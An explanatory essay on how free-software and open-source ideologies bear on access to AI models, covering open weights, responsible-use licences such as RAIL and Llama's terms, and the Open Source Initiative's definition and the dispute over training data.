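# Open-source ideologies and their views on access to AI

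## What open AI means and where the rival aims come from

An open AI model is one whose developer publishes enough of it for other people to run it on computers they choose. A closed model stays on its owner's machines, and customers reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, which lets their own programs send it requests. Supporters of open AI agree that developers should release models but disagree about why. Some want users to control the software they rely on. Some want scientists to be able to study how a model works inside, or companies to be able to build on it without asking permission. Others want to depend less on a few large firms or on another country. Programmers had much of this argument about ordinary software in 1998, and the AI debate still uses the vocabulary they settled on then.

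### Weights, data and code

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic on them. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the model predicts the next word in a passage from the training data, and the training code adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over trillions of words. The weights store what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. But they do not come with the training data, and nobody can fully determine from the weights what that data contained.

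Katie Steen-James sorts models by which of these components outsiders can get, in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). The Initiative is the non-profit that has kept the official definition of open-source software since 1998. In practice the differences come down to this:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | Access to a service | The weights | Weights, code, and the training data or a detailed account of it |
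| Where people can run it | On the provider's servers | On their own hardware, or with any host they choose | The same |
| How they can change it | Through instructions, and any tuning the provider sells | By training it further on their own data | Also by altering the code or data and training again |
| What they can study | Its answers | Its answers and its internal numbers | Also how training produced them |

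Moving from a closed model to an open-weight one mainly gives users more control. Someone with the weights pays for hardware and electricity instead of a provider's fees, and can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own data) without sharing that data with the developer. The developer loses control to the same extent. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that a company that has published weights can no longer patch the copies, enforce its safeguards or prevent a harmful use.

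Open-source AI mainly adds understanding. Steen-James gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, which published the full training dataset and checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Researchers could therefore insert new information into the data and watch the model memorise or forget it. With weights alone, they could have trained new facts into a model but could not have known whether its earlier training data had contained them. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, agree that code and weights without documentation and training data do not give people the same freedoms as open-source software. The Initiative accordingly asks for information about the data in its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024.

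Few well-known models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the definition requires. So most of what companies and governments call open-source AI is open-weight AI. Nobel and colleagues note that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats the two as the same thing.

### Sharing code before anyone argued about it

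For roughly the first four decades of digital computing, people who bought a computer could usually read the source code of its software, the instructions as programmers write them. According to Shreeharsh Kelkar's *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot...* (2026), this was because the buyers were often research laboratories and other organisations that did their own programming. A program written for one machine seldom ran on another, so manufacturers supplied the code and customers adapted it.

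Unix, the operating system that Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie had working at Bell Labs by 1970, spread through universities in a similar way. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, did not know what to do with it. The company licensed it to computer science departments for 150 to 800 dollars, without royalties, and did not object to changes that stayed inside the laboratory. People shared software in those years to get their machines to do things, and they needed no principle to justify it. Computer users could usually program, which matters a good deal for Kelkar's later argument.

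By the early 1980s, many companies were selling software without its source code. In late 1983, Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, announced that he would build GNU, a complete operating system that anyone could share and change. In *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman* (Hall, 2026), he recalls that he and his collaborators could write the code, but most customers had come to see the power of software companies as legitimate, and "it rarely occurred to them that things could be otherwise". Most did not know what they had lost because they had never used the shared software of earlier years.

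Stallman's *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* defines free software as software that people can run, study, change, and redistribute with or without changes. The Open Source Initiative lists these as four freedoms, to use, study, modify and share, and adds that nobody should need the rights holder's permission to exercise them. "Free" is meant as in "free speech" and does not refer to price.

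Stallman and his colleagues designed the GNU General Public License to make the freedoms last. Copyright normally lets an author forbid copying, but this licence uses it to let anybody copy and alter the program, provided that they pass on the same rights with any copy they distribute. Programmers call this copyleft. Stallman's reasons are moral. He regards software that withholds the freedoms as "a social problem", and his remedy is to stop using it, however good it is.

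### The new name of 1998

On January 23, 1998, Netscape, whose web browser was losing ground to Microsoft's, announced that it would publish the browser's source code. Christopher Kelty (2008) describes in *Two Bits* how the company's managers came to accept the idea. Jamie Zawinski, a programmer, had urged his colleagues to let outside volunteers improve the product. He could show that this was efficient engineering, but he could not make a business case for it, and managers saw it as giving away the company's property. Then Frank Hecker, a sales manager, wrote an internal paper that presented the source code as a product. He argued that Netscape had already grown fast by giving away the finished browser and could try the same with the code.

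Eric Raymond, a programmer whose writing had helped persuade Netscape, saw a chance to persuade other businesses. In *Helping Netscape Make History*, he argues for dropping the term "free software" because people cannot tell what "free" means and because the term "makes a lot of corporate types nervous". Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, coined the replacement, "open source". She writes in *How I coined the term 'open source'* that she wanted a phrase newcomers and businesses would understand, and that she was not concerned about the old term's political connotations.

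Raymond planned to offer executives three ways of making money: selling support for free code, using free code to promote paid products, and letting outsiders write the supporting software for a company's hardware. He also argued that software reviewed by many programmers is more reliable than software whose code stays secret. In *The Origins of 'Open Source'* he describes his method as "in effect a marketing campaign". Looking back nine years later, in the Open Source Initiative's *Yes, the 'open source' label is still relevant and powerful*, he calls it "a cold-blooded exercise in rebranding" and says that it worked. He had also come to value the new name for including programmers who had shared code for years and wanted nothing to do with Stallman's ideology, an effect he had not planned.

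Raymond reported at the time that Stallman would accept the term if somebody could convince him that the definition behind it was no weaker, but Stallman did not accept it. In *It's Still Free Software*, a message dated February 16, Stallman (1998) concedes that "free" misleads people about price, but he thinks "open source" misleads them more because it suggests only that they can look at the code. His larger worry is that, after the campaign succeeds, people who came to free software because it works well will leave once a company offers them something that works better, unless somebody has taught them to value the freedom for its own sake.

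In his later essay, he tests this with the case of a company that produces a powerful, reliable closed program. The pure open-source enthusiast is surprised and asks for a copy. The free-software activist turns it down and supports work on a free replacement.

AI buyers now face this choice regularly. According to Mozilla, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, were closed on September 1, 2026, and the next four were open. Someone who valued openness only for producing the most capable software had no reason then to prefer an open model. A follower of Raymond could answer that price is also a practical advantage, since Mozilla puts the best open model only three points behind the leader at 60 percent of the cost. That is a fair reply, but unlike Stallman's argument, it makes the case for openness depend on future prices.

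The two philosophies can also disagree about a single product. Some manufacturers publish the source code of a device's software but build the device to reject any version they have not signed. The code meets the open-source criteria, which concern its licence, but Stallman calls such devices "tyrants" because the owner cannot usefully run a changed version. Such cases are exceptions. Stallman acknowledges that the two terms cover almost the same range of programs, and people from both sides have often worked on the same projects.

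### One practice, several purposes

Gabriella Coleman's *The Political Agnosticism of Free and Open Source Software* (2004), an anthropological study of these programmers, gives the most convincing explanation of how people with such different aims could cooperate so well. When she asked whether their software had a political agenda, the developers firmly said no. They would happily see a panel on free software at an anti-globalisation conference, but would object if anyone claimed that anti-globalisation was one of free software's goals. Their licences likewise grant everyone identical rights, whatever their purposes.

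That left other people to supply the purposes. IBM told its customers that the software gave them "market agility". Activists at Indymedia, a group of left-wing news sites that ran almost entirely on free software, loved its anti-capitalist potential. The commons movement, which wants to renew democracy by creating public goods, modelled its licences on those of free software. Coleman (2006) reports that the developers also differed among themselves. Some had chosen copyleft out of deep ethical conviction but were uncomfortable pressing their ethics on others, while other developers "really disliked any whiff of moralism".

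So nobody can infer a person's aims from their choice of an open licence. Coleman still thinks the software had a political effect. Thousands of people produced good programs while giving up the usual exclusive rights, which weakened the standard claim that innovation needs strict intellectual property. They had not agreed to seek this effect, and mostly did not intend it.

Kelty dates the quarrel over purposes to 1998 and 1999, when free software was succeeding. He writes that programmers recognised they were all doing the same thing and began "almost immediately, to argue about why". By 2013 his view was bleaker, and he wrote in an essay that Kelkar quotes, "There is no free software. And the problem it solved is yet with us." Programs under free licences still existed, but Kelkar takes Kelty to mean that sharing source code is a means, and that by 2013 people were using it for quite different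 ends from the one free software started with. *Desired Becomings*, a reply to Kelty from feminist epistemology (which studies how power and knowledge are linked), agrees that the "domesticated forms" of open source deserve study, but it objects to changing the subject and defends attention to free software's critical power.

Kelkar brought the argument to AI in October 2026, in response to Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher. Recht wants his colleagues to build a research community outside the large AI companies, with its own people, data and computing power, and with open weights as a first step. Kelkar says the open-source movement set out to free computer users but freed developers instead, which he attributes to changes in the world around it rather than to corruption or betrayal. He worries that the people who would join Recht's community favor similar methods but have different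 goals. Unless they reconcile those goals, he expects open-source AI to end up as free software did.

Much supports his account. The freedom to change a program is most valuable to people who can program. The typical computer user could do so in 1970, but very few people can now. The developers Coleman describes also fit his account. They valued free software mainly for personal reasons, because it protected the code they learned from and built on, and they saw its usefulness to everyone else as a welcome side effect.

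Stallman accepts part of the diagnosis. He complains that most of the tens of millions of people who use GNU/Linux have never heard of the ethical reasons for it. But he would resist the idea that the freedoms are only for programmers, because he values them for the sharing and cooperation they make possible. People who cannot read code still benefit when someone else removes a spying feature and shares the cleaned version. He also disagrees with Kelkar about the cause. Stallman blames advocates who kept quiet about freedom to please business, which implies that better advocacy might have saved the original aim. If Kelkar is right that circumstances were the cause, better advocacy would probably not have been enough.

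Evidence from AI is mixed. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tooling. Developers' most common complaint, made by 27 percent, was the cost of infrastructure and computing. If professionals find this hard, a formal right to modify weights does little by itself for anyone else. But Mozilla also describes farmers in East Africa, who aren't developers, getting a diagnosis by pointing a phone at a cassava leaf. The model is small enough to run on the handset, so it works without a signal and no provider can switch it off.

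### Four questions and the camps they separate

Disagreement over the aims of openness mattered little for software, because publishing the source code under a suitable licence satisfied nearly everyone. No single step does the same for AI. Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components, including computing power, data, source code, weights and the people who do the work, and each can be more or less open than the rest. A hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building can manage with the weights. A scientist who wants to know why the model gives a certain answer may need the training data. A rival who wants to train a comparable model also needs enormous computing power, which a licence cannot supply. Paris and colleagues stress that when few organisations can afford to train a capable model, publishing the code and the know-how does not spread the capability.

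Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, is more hostile to the comparison with software. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she accuses promoters of open-source AI of "narrative arbitrage". She says they rely on open-source software's reputation for spreading power and allowing scrutiny, though those virtues "do not cleanly map on to AI". She grants that reusing a model is useful, as is running one in a factory without sending confidential data to a cloud company.

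Legal pressure is new as well. Nobel and colleagues observe that governments never came close to banning open-source software as such, whereas lawmakers have already considered licensing and certification schemes that open releases of the most advanced models could not satisfy. Advocates of open AI therefore have to say which limits they could accept, a question that hardly arose in 1998.

Four questions show what each of them wants: whom openness should serve, whose power they fear, what a developer must release for the aim to succeed, and which limits on access they can accept without giving the aim up. Stallman would have said that openness should serve the user and that he feared the power of the software company. Raymond would have named the business customer and Microsoft. He meant to open his pitch by asking executives whether they had any bigger problem than Microsoft crushing them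 within five years. The two men nearly agreed on what a developer must release, which is why their alliance held. In AI, that question divides people almost as much as the question of whom openness should serve.

The main camps are these, though one person or company may belong to several, and the backers of an open letter of July 2026 drew on more than one:

- Software-freedom advocates, Stallman's heirs, hold that anyone who uses a model should be free to run, study, change and share it for any purpose.
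- Supporters of responsible-use licences want developers to share models on terms that forbid certain harmful uses.
- Open-science advocates want the data and training code as well as the weights, because they think nobody can properly check or learn from a model without them.
- Advocates of permissionless innovation, such as the venture-capital firm behind a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, want people to build and release models without prior approval, and expect more competition and lower prices as a result.
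- Opponents of concentrated corporate power want people and smaller organisations to own their AI instead of renting it from a few large companies, though some of them share Whittaker's doubt that releasing models achieves this.
- The public AI camp, represented by *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), holds that the old compromise between community and commerce is failing for the largest models, and that public institutions should fund and govern alternatives.
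- Advocates of national independence want their country to be able to run its AI without a foreign supplier, and the American version of the view wants other countries to build on American models.
- Advocates of restriction accept many open releases but want developers to hold back the weights of models that people could misuse to do serious harm.

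## Freedom to use for any purpose, and licences that forbid some uses

The first of the four freedoms in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, known as freedom zero, is "the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose". The Open Source Initiative's definition has the same effect, because it forbids licences that discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or against fields of endeavour (point 6). If a language model's licence meets either definition, anyone who has the weights may run them for any task, and the developer cannot use the licence to exclude a rival company, a police force or a tobacco advertiser.

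Freedom zero does not exempt anyone from the law. As Stallman points out in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, fraud committed with a free program is still fraud. The dispute is about whether developers should add their own prohibitions, especially where the law permits a harmful use or fails to stop it.

### Why its defenders accept uses they detest

Stallman argues that restrictions on use would fail, and that they would be wrong even if they worked. To show why they would fail, he gives the example of a licence that forbids using a program for torture. Developers enforce licences through the state's courts, and a state that wants to torture people will ignore the licence. He writes that when victims of American torture sued the government, judges dismissed the cases because the treatment was a national security secret. He expects they would dismiss a developer's suit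 too.

Even where courts would enforce restrictions, people disagree about which uses are unethical. PETA, the animal-rights group, once proposed a licence forbidding any use that causes pain to vertebrates. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals, so he would not want PETA to succeed. He would also oppose a ban on military use, since he is not a pacifist and has encouraged armies to adopt free software, which they can inspect for back doors. If every author wrote such preferences into a licence, an operating system's users would have to check the terms of hundreds of components before each task. He thinks most people would give up and use proprietary software.

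That last argument is somewhat weaker for AI, because an application may depend on hundreds of software libraries but usually relies on only a few models. Still, Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, advises teams to audit the licences of all their datasets and weights, because restrictions on one model can affect everything built on it.

Stallman's moral objection would apply even to a single restriction. He compares a general-purpose program to a pen. People will write horrible things with pens, including orders to torture a dissident, but he thinks the manufacturer must not have power over what its customers write. The GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?* extends this objection to licensing in general, arguing that programmers' supposed freedom to choose any licence they like is really power over other people.

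Defenders of freedom zero refuse to make exceptions for people they despise. An advocate who writes as jxself observes that people who value free licences for the contributions they bring in can easily justify a clause against "the bad guys", who may contribute nothing. People who think users are entitled to control their own computing cannot justify such a clause, because the entitlement does not depend on the user's character.

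The open-source side has a more practical reason for allowing any use. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, said open source has never restricted fields of use because "you can't know beforehand what can happen in the future, good or bad" (quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*).

Stallman thinks developers can legitimately influence how people use their work only by choosing what to build. They don't have to write a feature that mainly serves uses they disapprove of. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could leave dangerous biology papers out of the training data and still release the model under a free licence. This gives developers less precise control over AI than over ordinary software, because a model learns abilities from its data that nobody chose to include, and users can train some of the missing knowledge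 back in.

### The case for forbidding some uses

Matthew Garrett (2019), a free-software developer who blogs as mjg59, described a gap in copyleft that bothers supporters of use restrictions. Copyleft protects the freedom to share code, but it does not stop anyone from using that code to take away freedoms unrelated to software. Governments were increasingly using technology for mass surveillance, detention and even genocide, and Garrett thought programmers could legitimately feel appalled at helping them. He doubted one early remedy, the JSON licence, which covers some software for a common data format. It requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and nobody can say clearly what those words cover.

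Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License, also from 2019, was an attempt to supply the missing standard. Its first version forbade activities that knowingly endanger people's well-being, and later versions refer to internationally recognised human rights. That partly answers Stallman, since human rights are much less idiosyncratic than one programmer's views on a subject such as eating meat. Ehmke is a leading figure in the ethical source movement, which would curtail freedom zero while generally keeping the other three. *'Ethical Source'*, a chapter in the research practice handbook The Turing Way, describes adoption of such licences as relatively limited.

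AI developers tried the idea on a much larger scale. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers, released the language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. The licence lets people run, modify and share the model but forbids a list of uses, such as interpreting medical results or predicting that somebody will commit a crime.

Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), a member of the RAIL Initiative who worked at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, begins his defence with developers who want to release a model openly but worry about how people will use it. If they must either release it without conditions or keep it back, some will keep it back, so a licence with a few prohibitions may lead to more sharing than a strict insistence on freedom zero. Paris and colleagues agree that OpenRAIL, the more permissive branch of the family, preserves many desirable properties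 of openness. They add that misuse is a central risk with open models but was a less common concern with traditional software. The volunteers behind Responsible AI Licenses are also trying to standardise the clauses, which would spare users some of the incompatible lists that Stallman fears.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, objects to unrestricted use for a different reason. It recorded Māori speakers and used the recordings to build speech recognition for their language. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship, the broadcaster looks after the data on the community's behalf. Outsiders need permission to use the data, which depends on whether the use benefits Māori. The broadcaster mainly worries that foreign companies will take the recordings and sell the language back to the people who supplied it.

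This case is difficult for the pen analogy. Stallman's example considers only a maker and a buyer, but a speech model also depends on the people who read sentences aloud for it, and they may care what happens to the recordings. Stallman could correctly answer that a licence requiring permission still gives one organisation power over every later user. But whether that power is objectionable depends on whether the speakers have a claim on the model, which Stallman's theory about programmers and users does not settle.

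### From release to lawsuit

Meta, for example, restricts the use of Llama 4, a family of models it released in April 2025. Anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or distributes any part of the model, agrees to Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). The agreement incorporates the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in which users promise not to use Llama for the listed purposes or allow others to do so. These purposes include crimes such as fraud and human trafficking, as well as activities that are often lawful, such as military work and operating critical infrastructure.

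A user who fine-tunes the model and shares the result must include a copy of the agreement, so the same prohibitions apply to the next person. Sonar explains that RAIL restrictions also apply to modified versions. This technique resembles copyleft, except that it passes on prohibitions as well as permissions.

If somebody breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and that person must then stop using the model and delete it. Meta can also sue, but only in California courts. People harmed by the forbidden use are not parties to the agreement, so they would ordinarily have to rely on some other law. Meta gives an email address for reporting violations but makes no commitment to act on the reports. RAIL likewise leaves enforcement to whoever issued the licence, and The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models* describes the enforcement mechanisms as still in development. A university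 research group that issued such a licence could have to pay lawyers to enforce it.

The legal basis for restricting use is also uncertain. Free-software licences rely on copyright, and Stallman thinks that conditions on use stretch it dangerously, as if a book's licence restricted how readers could use the information in it. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights at all, because a machine computes them. If it does not, the developer has to rely on a contract, and someone who got a copy from a third party could argue that they never agreed to one.

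A developer can hardly begin to enforce a licence against an anonymous violator, because it would have to learn of the use, connect it to the model and find somebody to sue. Even if the developer ends the licence, every copy of the model will still work.

A licensor may be unable to stop a violator abroad, even one that is easy to identify. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army described a military chatbot they had built on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised but had few practical means of stopping it. In November of that year Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama, despite its general ban on military applications. These decisions illustrate Stallman's point about power, because a company decided which armies were allowed to use the software.

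### Whether the terms bind only the law-abiding

Critics conclude that use restrictions mostly stop people who would have behaved well anyway. Stallman likens them to pushing an object with a long strand of cooked spaghetti. John Weitzmann of Wikimedia has also argued that they are ineffective, according to the Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI*. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) writes that omissions in Open RAIL-M, a reusable licence for models, left him wondering how far its drafters meant to go after unethical users and how far they only wanted to express concern.

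Muñoz Ferrandis replies that a licence can be a social institution. Contracts help people cooperate with strangers they might otherwise distrust, and he thinks a widely shared licence could set norms for how a community uses its models. On this view, most of the benefit comes without a lawsuit. An engineer whose manager wants to build a crime-prediction tool on BLOOM can point out that the licence forbids it, and the company's lawyers will probably agree. If the company goes ahead, the model's developer has grounds to demand that it stop, which an ordinary open-source licence would not provide.

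The critics and Muñoz Ferrandis seem to have different violators in mind. A bank or a hospital chain will usually comply with a licence because it has assets, a reputation and a legal department, while a fraudster or a hostile army loses almost nothing by breaking one. Use restrictions are therefore most promising for preventing objectionable but lawful uses by respectable organisations, and close to useless for preventing the cyberattacks and weapons that dominate the debate about dangerous models.

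Vague terms in these licences will also deter some respectable companies whose plans nobody meant to forbid. It is hard to tell how well users comply with the licences. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) calls for more research into their effectiveness and limitations.

### The commercial terms in the Llama licence

Meta's licence also contains a restriction that preventing harm cannot explain. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before a Llama version came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. The clause appeared with Llama 2 in 2023, and Meta kept it in the *Llama 3.2 Community License* and the Llama 4 licence. Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals and mentioned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

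Meta counts users only in the month before a version's release, which supports that reading. A start-up that passes 700 million users two years later needs no further permission for that version, while a company that was already over the threshold needs permission even for a charitable project. A safety rule would have to depend on what people do with the model.

Meta's licence for Llama 2 contained another commercial term, a ban on using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Mitchell (2024) found in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* that Meta had dropped this ban in Llama 3.1. The Llama 4 licence allows users to train other models this way, but the name of any resulting model they distribute must start with "Llama".

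Meta also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. This exclusion fits neither category neatly, and the policy gives no reason for it. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* criticises a similar unexplained exclusion in the Llama 3 series.

The Open Source Initiative treats ethical and commercial conditions as equally disqualifying. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it lists Llama 2's limit on certain businesses separately from the purposes the licence forbids, and finds that both fall short of the definition of open source. Its underlying objection is that users should be able to decide how to use technology without having to deal with another party. Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at RedMonk, illustrated the problem with the user threshold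 for businesses by asking people to imagine that Linux was open source "unless you worked at Facebook".

The difference matters more to supporters of RAIL, because their argument about harm can justify a ban on crime prediction but not a ban on competitors. A company that puts both bans in one licence also gives people a reason to distrust its ethical terms. Meta could still use the other half of RAIL's defence and argue that a licence inconveniencing a few giant companies leaves everyone else better off than if Meta had released nothing. That is a reasonable argument for publishing the model, but not for calling it open source.

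### The Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy

The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded in 1985, has become more explicit about AI licences. In January 2025 it told people not to use Llama 3.1 or any other software under the same licence. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *FSF* (2025), it objected that the licence purports to give Meta powers that only democratically elected lawmakers should exercise.

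In April 2026 the Foundation called RAIL licences nonfree and unethical, in a statement quoted at length in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. It objected that the licences forbid harmful uses but do not require developers to provide what users need to control their own computing, including the training inputs and source code. A company can therefore adopt a responsible-sounding licence and keep its power over users. The Foundation prefers to reduce injustice through strong copyleft and public support for tools that respect freedom.

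The statement's summary, reposted by wxie (2026) in *RAIL*, holds that any licence denying users their freedom is "by definition nonfree and unethical". The definition establishes that RAIL is nonfree, but it cannot establish that RAIL is unethical, which Ehmke and RAIL's creators dispute.

The Foundation has itself separated the two ideas when discussing training data. In 2024 it accepted that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold data such as personal medical records. It would still call the resulting application nonfree, but said that using it "could be ethically excusable". *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes the passage. The best defence of treating this case differently from a licence that forbids some uses is probably that keeping a patient's records private does not restrict what anyone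 may do with the model.

The same concern about control came up in September 2026, after California's governor ordered a study of compulsory emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models. *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (Hall, 2026) reports that Greg Farough, the Foundation's campaigns manager, objected to centralising the power to shut models down, especially in the companies that supply them, but not to shutoffs themselves. He did not trust even a well-intentioned independent body to verify the switch. Hall takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to activate the switch.

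The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects and enforces their licences, agrees that the Llama terms are unacceptable. Its director, Karen Sandler, said in 2023 that the user threshold alone made Llama 2 non-free. The Conservancy's standard for AI is deliberately ambitious. Its *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* says that the proposal may seem unrealistic, but that nearly every proposal in the history of free software did too. For programmers who use today's systems in the meantime, the charity gives practical advice in its *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC*.

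In July 2026 the Conservancy's Bradley Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, defended a rule that resembles a use restriction. A bill before the California legislature would make AI providers include certain transparency requirements in their licences. If a provider knew that an identifiable licensee had modified a system so that it no longer complied, the provider would have to end that licence within 72 hours. The bill did not require providers to monitor anyone, so it would have little effect on anonymous users.

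GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, argued that this conflicted with open-source licences, which are irrevocable. Kühn answers that the GNU General Public License also ends when somebody breaks its terms, and that it already requires anyone who cannot comply with both the licence and the law to stop distributing the program. He adds that none of the widely used systems comes close to being free software.

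Kühn is right that an irrevocable licence can still have conditions. But the General Public License ends when a distributor fails to pass on other people's freedoms, whereas the Californian rule would end a licence because of how someone modified the program. Someone who wanted to publish weights under a plain permissive licence would have to add a term that limits modification. Kühn can accept this because he thinks the requirements serve users. A legislature would also be setting them, which answers the Foundation's complaint that companies make law through licences.

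### How common the restrictions are

Use restrictions spread quickly after BLOOM. The share of models with such restrictions rose from close to zero in mid-2022 to more than 20 percent eighteen months later, partly because major developers adopted them, according to a study described in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*. By January 2024 Hugging Face hosted 41,700 repositories under RAIL licences and 3,566 under the Llama 2 licence.

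Several prominent models released in 2025 have licences that do not limit the purposes for which people may use them. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence in January, and OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 in August. Meta, however, kept its use restrictions in Llama 4, released in April. These examples do not show what share of repositories restricted use in 2025 or 2026. That share would also be a poor guide to actual use, because one popular model can get more use than thousands of obscure ones.

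Pressure from users may be part of the explanation. A commenter in the Slashdot discussion of Llama 3.1 reported that people on Reddit's AI forums criticised large developers for not using licences like MIT or Apache, and that some refused even to test models with terms like those of Llama or Google's Gemma. If developers are dropping use restrictions to win such people over, freedom zero is spreading more for Raymond's reasons than for Stallman's.

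## Openness for study and the dispute over training data

DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits any use, but a scientist who downloads the model still cannot find out what text it learned from. People who value openness mainly for research object to this lack of information more than to most restrictions on use. They want outsiders to be able to check a developer's claims, repeat the work and build on it. They fear that otherwise only a few companies will be able to tell whether their own results are sound.

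Suppose a company announces that its model scored 90 percent on a medical exam. The model may have learned medicine, or it may have seen the questions and answers during training. Researchers with the weights can reword the questions and see whether the score drops, which would suggest that the model had seen the exam. If they also have the training data, they can search it for the exam.

Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, compares weights released alone to an exe file, which people can run but not read. He also thinks sharing made the field productive. He describes decades in which researchers shared tasks, data and code and competed in public for the best score, a practice he calls "frictionless reproducibility", a phrase from the statistician David Donoho. He traces the practice to 1960s work on digit recognition at Bell Labs and credits it with later advances in image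 classification and predicting protein shapes.

This history shows that sharing works, but not that progress depends on it. Recht himself finds today's technology more amazing than he ever imagined, and companies developed much of it in secret. He could reply that those companies started from methods others had published.

Researchers can still do a good deal of science with a model's weights alone. They can examine its internal calculations or test how easily someone can train away its safeguards. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) names several Llama and Qwen models among the key releases for research, although he classes them as open-weight only. He helped build Olmo, which competes with them, so he has no obvious reason to overstate their value.

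### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. When the Initiative turned to AI, it was unclear to everyone what that form was, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. The Initiative asked volunteers to analyse existing systems and judge which components people needed. The volunteers rated the code for training and data processing as more important for modifying a system than the data itself.

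By May 2024, the Open Source Initiative's draft 0.0.8 asked developers for information about their data instead of the data itself. Contributors argued about this more than anything else. On the initiative's forum, a thread called "Training data access" drew 65 replies, while the thread on draft 0.0.8 drew ten.

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 that October. A developer who wants to call a model open source must provide three things:

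- **Weights**, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them. The definition mentions checkpoints only as something a developer might include.
- **Code**, meaning everything used to train and run the system, including the programs that filtered the data.
- **Data information**, detailed enough for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list the data that are public or that third parties supply, and say where to get them, even if the supplier charges a fee.

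In its published answers, the Initiative goes a little further than the definition's text and expects developers to share all the data they legally can. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) reports that Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, said the definition required more than many supposedly open models offered.

The volunteers also tested the definition on existing models. Olmo and Google's T5 passed, as did Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying training. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had unsuitable terms, or both.

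### Whether the data is part of the source

Objectors think the Initiative conceded the most important point, access to training data. In a forum thread on the previous draft, 0.0.7, one of them noted that the draft promised people the freedom to modify a system for any purpose but made sharing the data they would need to do so optional. On this view, the training data is the source code and the weights are the compiled result.

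The Initiative answers that people write software, whereas a model's behaviour emerges in training and is hard for even its developers to reproduce. It adds that practitioners do not always go back to the data when they modify a trained model. A participant in *Training data access* rejected the comparison with compiled code altogether, arguing that anyone with the model can see exactly which calculations it will perform, even without knowing the data.

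A defence on the website All Things Open compares data information to the GNU General Public License, which also requires the form best suited to making modifications. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company cannot satisfy that licence by publishing a detailed description of its source code.

Whether someone needs the training data depends on what they want to change. A hospital can fine-tune the weights to make a model write letters in its own style, but a publisher that wants a model with no trace of certain novels has to remove them from the data and train again. The definition serves the hospital well, but it serves the publisher only if the description of the data is good enough to rebuild the dataset. Withholding the data also keeps outsiders from helping to collect and curate it, which a contributor to *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* observed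 is most of the work on many models.

The Initiative replies on practical grounds that a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. A hospital, for example, cannot publish the patient records used to train a diagnostic model, but it can describe them precisely enough for another hospital to assemble records with the same structure and train its own version. Communities may likewise protect Indigenous knowledge under customs that do not fit open licences.

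Copyright affects far more data. In many places, the law lets developers copy works to train a model but not distribute the copies. If open projects had to publish their training data, they could not rely on this exception, while closed companies still could. Countries also define the public domain differently, so a work that is free to use in one may be protected in another. A developer may be confident enough of its legal position to train on a text without being able to promise others that they can do the same.

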